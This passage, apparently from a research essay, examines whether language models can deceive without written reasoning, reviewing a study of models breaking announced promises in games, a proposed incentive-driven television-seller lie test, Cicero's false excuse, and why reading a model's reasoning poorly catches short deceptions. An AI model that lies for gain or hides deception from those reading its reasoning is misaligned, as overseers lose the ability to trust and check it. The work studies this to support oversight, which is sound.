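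The same method could test whether a model can deceive without writing out its reasoning first. Researchers would compare how often the model deceives when made to answer at once with how often it deceives after reasoning. If the rates were similar, the model would not need the written steps to deceive, and people reading them could not rely on finding the decision there.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) shows that current models readily break their word for gain. Nine models publicly announced what they would do in a strategic game, learned the other players' announcements, and then chose an action. The average rate of lying was 56.6%, and GPT-5's was 63.9%. But the prompt told the models to maximise their outcome, which makes breaking a promise look like part of the game. It also asked for brief reasoning along with the action. A model that changed its mind after learning the others'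 announcements had not lied when it made its own. The study is therefore good evidence of promise-breaking but not of deception planned within a forward pass.

Researchers could run a cleaner test by having a model play someone selling a television, telling it that the television overheats, and having a buyer ask about faults. They would measure the probability that the reply's first word is "no", before the model could write any reasoning. The seller's pay would depend on the sale price in one version and be fixed in another. If "no" were more likely when pay depended on the price, the model would be adjusting a lie to an incentive within a forward pass. Testing a base model and its post-trained version would help show whether this behaviour came from pretraining or post-training.

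Even a clear positive result wouldn't show that the model had a hidden aim. For example, Cicero excused an absence by mentioning a girlfriend, but its planner only chose moves, which doesn't require such an excuse. Most likely, the language model had learned what people tend to say after being away for a while. The false statement may have won a player's trust, but the model need not have represented the truth or had any purpose in hiding it.

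A base model that has learned from dishonest sellers will lie when the text so far suggests a dishonest seller and tell the truth when it suggests an honest one. A hidden aim would have to persist without such cues. It would be evidence of a hidden aim if the model deceived people in unrelated tasks to bring about the same result, and changed its methods when the people checking on it changed theirs. Learning to predict liars doesn't by itself give a model such an aim, although later training on rewards might.

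If a model acquired such a goal, it might already know how to word a lie and recognise some occasions for telling one. Reading its written reasoning would then be a weak safeguard against short deceptions, such as leaving out one inconvenient fact. It would probably work better against long deceptions, because a model that has to keep track of the different stories it has told different people may need to write some of them down.
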